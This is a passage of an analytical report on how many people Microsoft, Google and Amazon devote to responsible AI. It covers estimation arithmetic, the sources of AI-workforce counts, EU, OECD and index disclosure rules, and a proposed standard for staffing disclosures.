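The Center for AI Policy compared responsible-AI staff from spring 2024 with AI staff from a year earlier. Microsoft's May 2023 announcement is much closer in date to the glass.ai count. With the 2023 figures of 350 people, 129 of them full time, the formula gives 151 full-time equivalents at p = 0.1 and 240 at p = 0.5, or 2.1 and 3.4 percent of AI staff. At p = 0.5, matching the dates lowers the estimate by about a fifth, from 4.3 to 3.4 percent.

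One could instead update the denominator. If Microsoft's AI staff grew by 20 percent in the year after the count, to about 8,560, then 300 full-time equivalents would be 3.5 percent of them. The Center for AI Policy wrote "at most" 4 percent because it expected such growth. But the share could exceed 4 percent, because the 300 was also an assumption. If Microsoft's part-timers spent four days a week on responsible AI, the share would be just over 5 percent of the original 7,133.

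### How glass.ai counted AI staff

The count first appeared in a Bloomberg column, *Amazon, Google Scramble To Keep Pace With OpenAI Despite Huge AI Teams* (Olson, 2023). According to the column, glass.ai used machine learning to search technology companies' websites and the LinkedIn profiles of thousands of their AI employees. It found 10,113 AI staff at Amazon, 7,133 at Microsoft and 4,970 at Google.

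Olson called these figures conservative because they left out software engineers who might well be working on AI. Leaving them out probably makes the 4 percent share too high. If Microsoft had as many uncounted engineers working on AI as glass.ai had counted staff, the denominator would double and the share would fall to 2.1 percent. The figures may also have missed layoffs that Amazon had just announced.

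The three totals may not describe the same kind of workforce either. An Amazon spokeswoman said the company's AI staff also worked on product recommendations, cloud computing and warehouse logistics. About 10,000 people had been working on the voice assistant Alexa in late 2022, and Olson expected a significant overlap with the 10,113. So a large part of Amazon's denominator was people who worked on an older kind of AI product. If each company had 100 responsible-AI staff, the share would be 1.0 percent at Amazon, 1.4 percent at Microsoft and 2.0 percent at Google, but some of that difference would come from the type of products they make.

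Different definitions of AI staff would produce different totals. OECD's *LinkedIn data* page explains that LinkedIn members report their own skills, and that since 2023 the AI skills have fallen into two groups. "AI engineering" includes machine learning and computer vision, while "AI literacy" includes prompt engineering and ChatGPT. A Microsoft salesperson who lists ChatGPT as a skill would count as AI staff if the definition covered both groups, but not if it covered only AI engineering.

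*Identifying the AI Development Workforce*, a paper from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, starts from jobs instead. It combines American job postings, which describe a position's duties, with workers' employment histories, education and skills. This method should be better at finding people who build AI than a search for fashionable skills. But a count limited to the United States would miss Microsoft's staff abroad, who made up 101,000 of its 221,000 employees in 2023.

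Microsoft's 307 is also not comparable with a headcount for the whole AI safety field, because it includes people who work on fairness, privacy and compliance as well as safety. *AI safety field growth analysis 2025* (2025) estimates that the equivalent of about 1,100 people work full time in the field, 600 of them in technical roles. Microsoft's 307 would be 28 percent of that total, but the percentage is meaningless because most of those 307 people might not count as working on AI safety.

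### Why the three companies can't be ranked

Google's hiring target of 200, divided by glass.ai's 4,970, is 4.0 percent, almost the same as the Center for AI Policy's result for Microsoft. This match is a coincidence and does not show that the two companies put similar effort into responsible AI. Google's 200 was a 2021 plan for one research organisation, while the Microsoft figure is an estimate of working time across the company in 2024.

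| Company | Unit stated | Date | Time commitment | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Over 400 people across the company | Spring 2024 | More than half full time | Part-timers' hours, numbers in most jobs, and any later total |
| Google | A target of 200 people in one research organisation | May 2021 | Not stated | Whether Google reached the target, and everyone outside the organisation |
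| Amazon | Responsible-AI teams, with no number | Late 2025 | One team described as "dedicated" | The number of people |

Journalists' figures for individual Google teams don't make the companies' shares comparable. The figure of roughly 90 people for Google DeepMind's responsibility team is more recent than the target, but Microsoft and Amazon haven't published the size of a similar team.

### What regulators and the OECD ask for

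The EU's Digital Services Act shows that a government can require staffing figures. Very large online platforms must report how many people they assign to moderating content in the EU, broken down by official language, and describe the moderators' qualifications, training and support. The rule covers YouTube, LinkedIn and Amazon's online store, so Google, Microsoft and Amazon each have to count at least one group of safety staff.

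Those counts can't replace a responsible-AI headcount, because most moderators deal with posts, videos or product listings, whether or not AI is involved. A breakdown by language can also double-count moderators who work in both French and German. But the law specifies the task, the service and the region, and Microsoft's figure of over 400 would be much easier to interpret if it were defined as precisely.

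The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI is closer in subject but requires less. All three companies have signed it, and its safety and security chapter commits them to giving the people who manage severe risks adequate resources, including staff, money, information and computing power. This is more specific than the "sufficient resources" of the Seoul commitments, but the code sets no minimum number of staff and doesn't require companies to publish how many they have. The companies may tell the EU's AI Office more than they tell the public.

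The OECD's voluntary reporting framework has no question about staff numbers, but it does cover research and investment, where Amazon gave exact sums. These include $20 million for the joint fairness programme with the National Science Foundation, $5 million in computing credits for an American safety consortium, and £5 million for an alignment project led by the UK AI Security Institute. Companies might therefore report full-time equivalents if the OECD added a question about them next to the existing one on staff training, though they may be more willing to publicise their donations than their staffing.

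### What the transparency and safety indices ask for

Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models scores AI developers on how much they disclose. The center's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025) includes reports on 13 companies. Google submitted its own report on Gemini 2.5 and Amazon submitted one on Nova Premier, but Microsoft isn't among the 13. The new indicators in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) cover data acquisition, model use and monitoring, not the size of safety teams.

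An index of this kind is also not well suited to company-wide headcounts, because each report covers one flagship model. Amazon could report how many people tested Nova Premier and for how many weeks. Those figures would help readers judge the release, but they would leave out reviewers who work on Amazon's other products.

The best existing headcount question is in the survey for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), in which a panel of experts grades leading AI companies. The institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, asked each company to describe its technical safety teams and give the approximate number of full-time equivalents in each. It also asked companies to count each person once, under their primary team, and to distinguish immediate product safety from longer-term research. These rules would prevent much of the double counting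 and confusion that make Google's team figures hard to add up.

Five companies returned the survey, and only the Chinese developer Z.ai gave a number, "10+", for a team that works on product safety. OpenAI named two leaders and eight subteams or projects, and Anthropic and Meta listed teams without their sizes. The question was well designed, but by the summer of 2026 it had produced no figure for Microsoft, Google or Amazon, because the published answers contain no staff number from Google DeepMind and the index doesn't assess the other two companies.

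Z.ai's answer also shows why companies shouldn't get too much credit for disclosing staff numbers. The panel gave Z.ai a D- overall, well below Anthropic's C+ and OpenAI's C, though neither of those companies disclosed a number. A company can also fill in the survey honestly and still leave out most of its responsible-AI staff, because the question covers only researchers and research engineers, not lawyers, policy specialists or trust and safety staff.

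### What a comparable disclosure would contain

A company could combine the best features of these models in about a page. The disclosure would need:

- a date, and a rule for who counts that stays the same from year to year
- the headcount and the full-time equivalent, with contractors on a separate line
- a breakdown by main job, with trust and safety and security staff shown separately
- the full-time equivalent for frontier model risk
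- the number of AI staff on the same date, and the definition behind it
- the reasons for any change since the previous year

Changes in who counts are easy to overlook. Suppose a company reports 240 full-time equivalents one year and 315 the next, an increase of 31 percent. It hired 30 people from outside, moved 25 over from other work, and lost 20, which brings the total to 275. The remaining 40 are security staff who did the same job the year before, when the company's definition excluded them. Without those 40, the increase is 15 percent. Microsoft reported 16.6 percent growth without this kind of breakdown.

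The frontier-risk line should also follow a published rule, such as counting people by their main task. Otherwise one company might include everyone who guards model weights, while another counts only those who test for biological or cyber capabilities. The first would look more careful even if both had the same number of people in each role.

### Objections to publishing staff numbers

Companies reasonably complain that embedded staff are hard to count. A product engineer might spend three weeks on a safety problem before a launch, then do no safety work for months. Recording every hour would take time away from the work and probably produce false precision.

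But even a yearly survey asking part-timers to choose a broad band for the share of their time they spend on responsible AI would help a lot. If 150 of Microsoft's 203 part-timers said less than a quarter, and the other 53 said between a quarter and three quarters, the full-time equivalent would be between 218 and 282. Without this information, it could be anywhere from 205 to 408, a range about three times as wide.

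A more serious objection is that published targets give managers a reason to relabel existing jobs. Full-time equivalents may be even easier to inflate than headcounts, because outsiders can't see how employees divide their time. If Microsoft raised its estimate of p from 0.1 to 0.5, it would report 81 more full-time equivalents even if nobody's work changed.

The risk that companies will relabel staff is a good argument against setting a quota, such as 5 percent of AI staff. It is a weaker argument against disclosure, because companies can already relabel staff and readers have little chance of noticing. Listing hires, transfers and changes of definition separately would make relabeling easier to spot. An outside auditor could also interview a sample of the people counted and ask what they did last month. Some managers would still exaggerate, but they would have to make claims that colleagues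 and former employees could contradict.

The third objection will probably become stronger with time, because automated testing weakens the link between the number of staff and the amount of work done. Amazon uses both automated and manual red teaming to test its Nova models. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that an AI system reviews the full conversations of its internal coding agents, which is more than any realistic number of employees could read, and alerts staff to suspicious actions. A company that replaces 20 manual testers with five engineers and a good automated system may be testing more while its headcount falls by 15.

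A staff number should appear next to some measure of the work, such as how many models the company tested, how much computing power it used for safety tests, and how often the results delayed a release. The EU code already lists computing power alongside staff as a resource. Staff numbers still matter because people have to design the tests, investigate the alerts and argue for a delay when a product team wants to launch. If a company doubles its automated tests but has only two people to look into the failures, the shortage will show in the staff number but not in the number of tests.
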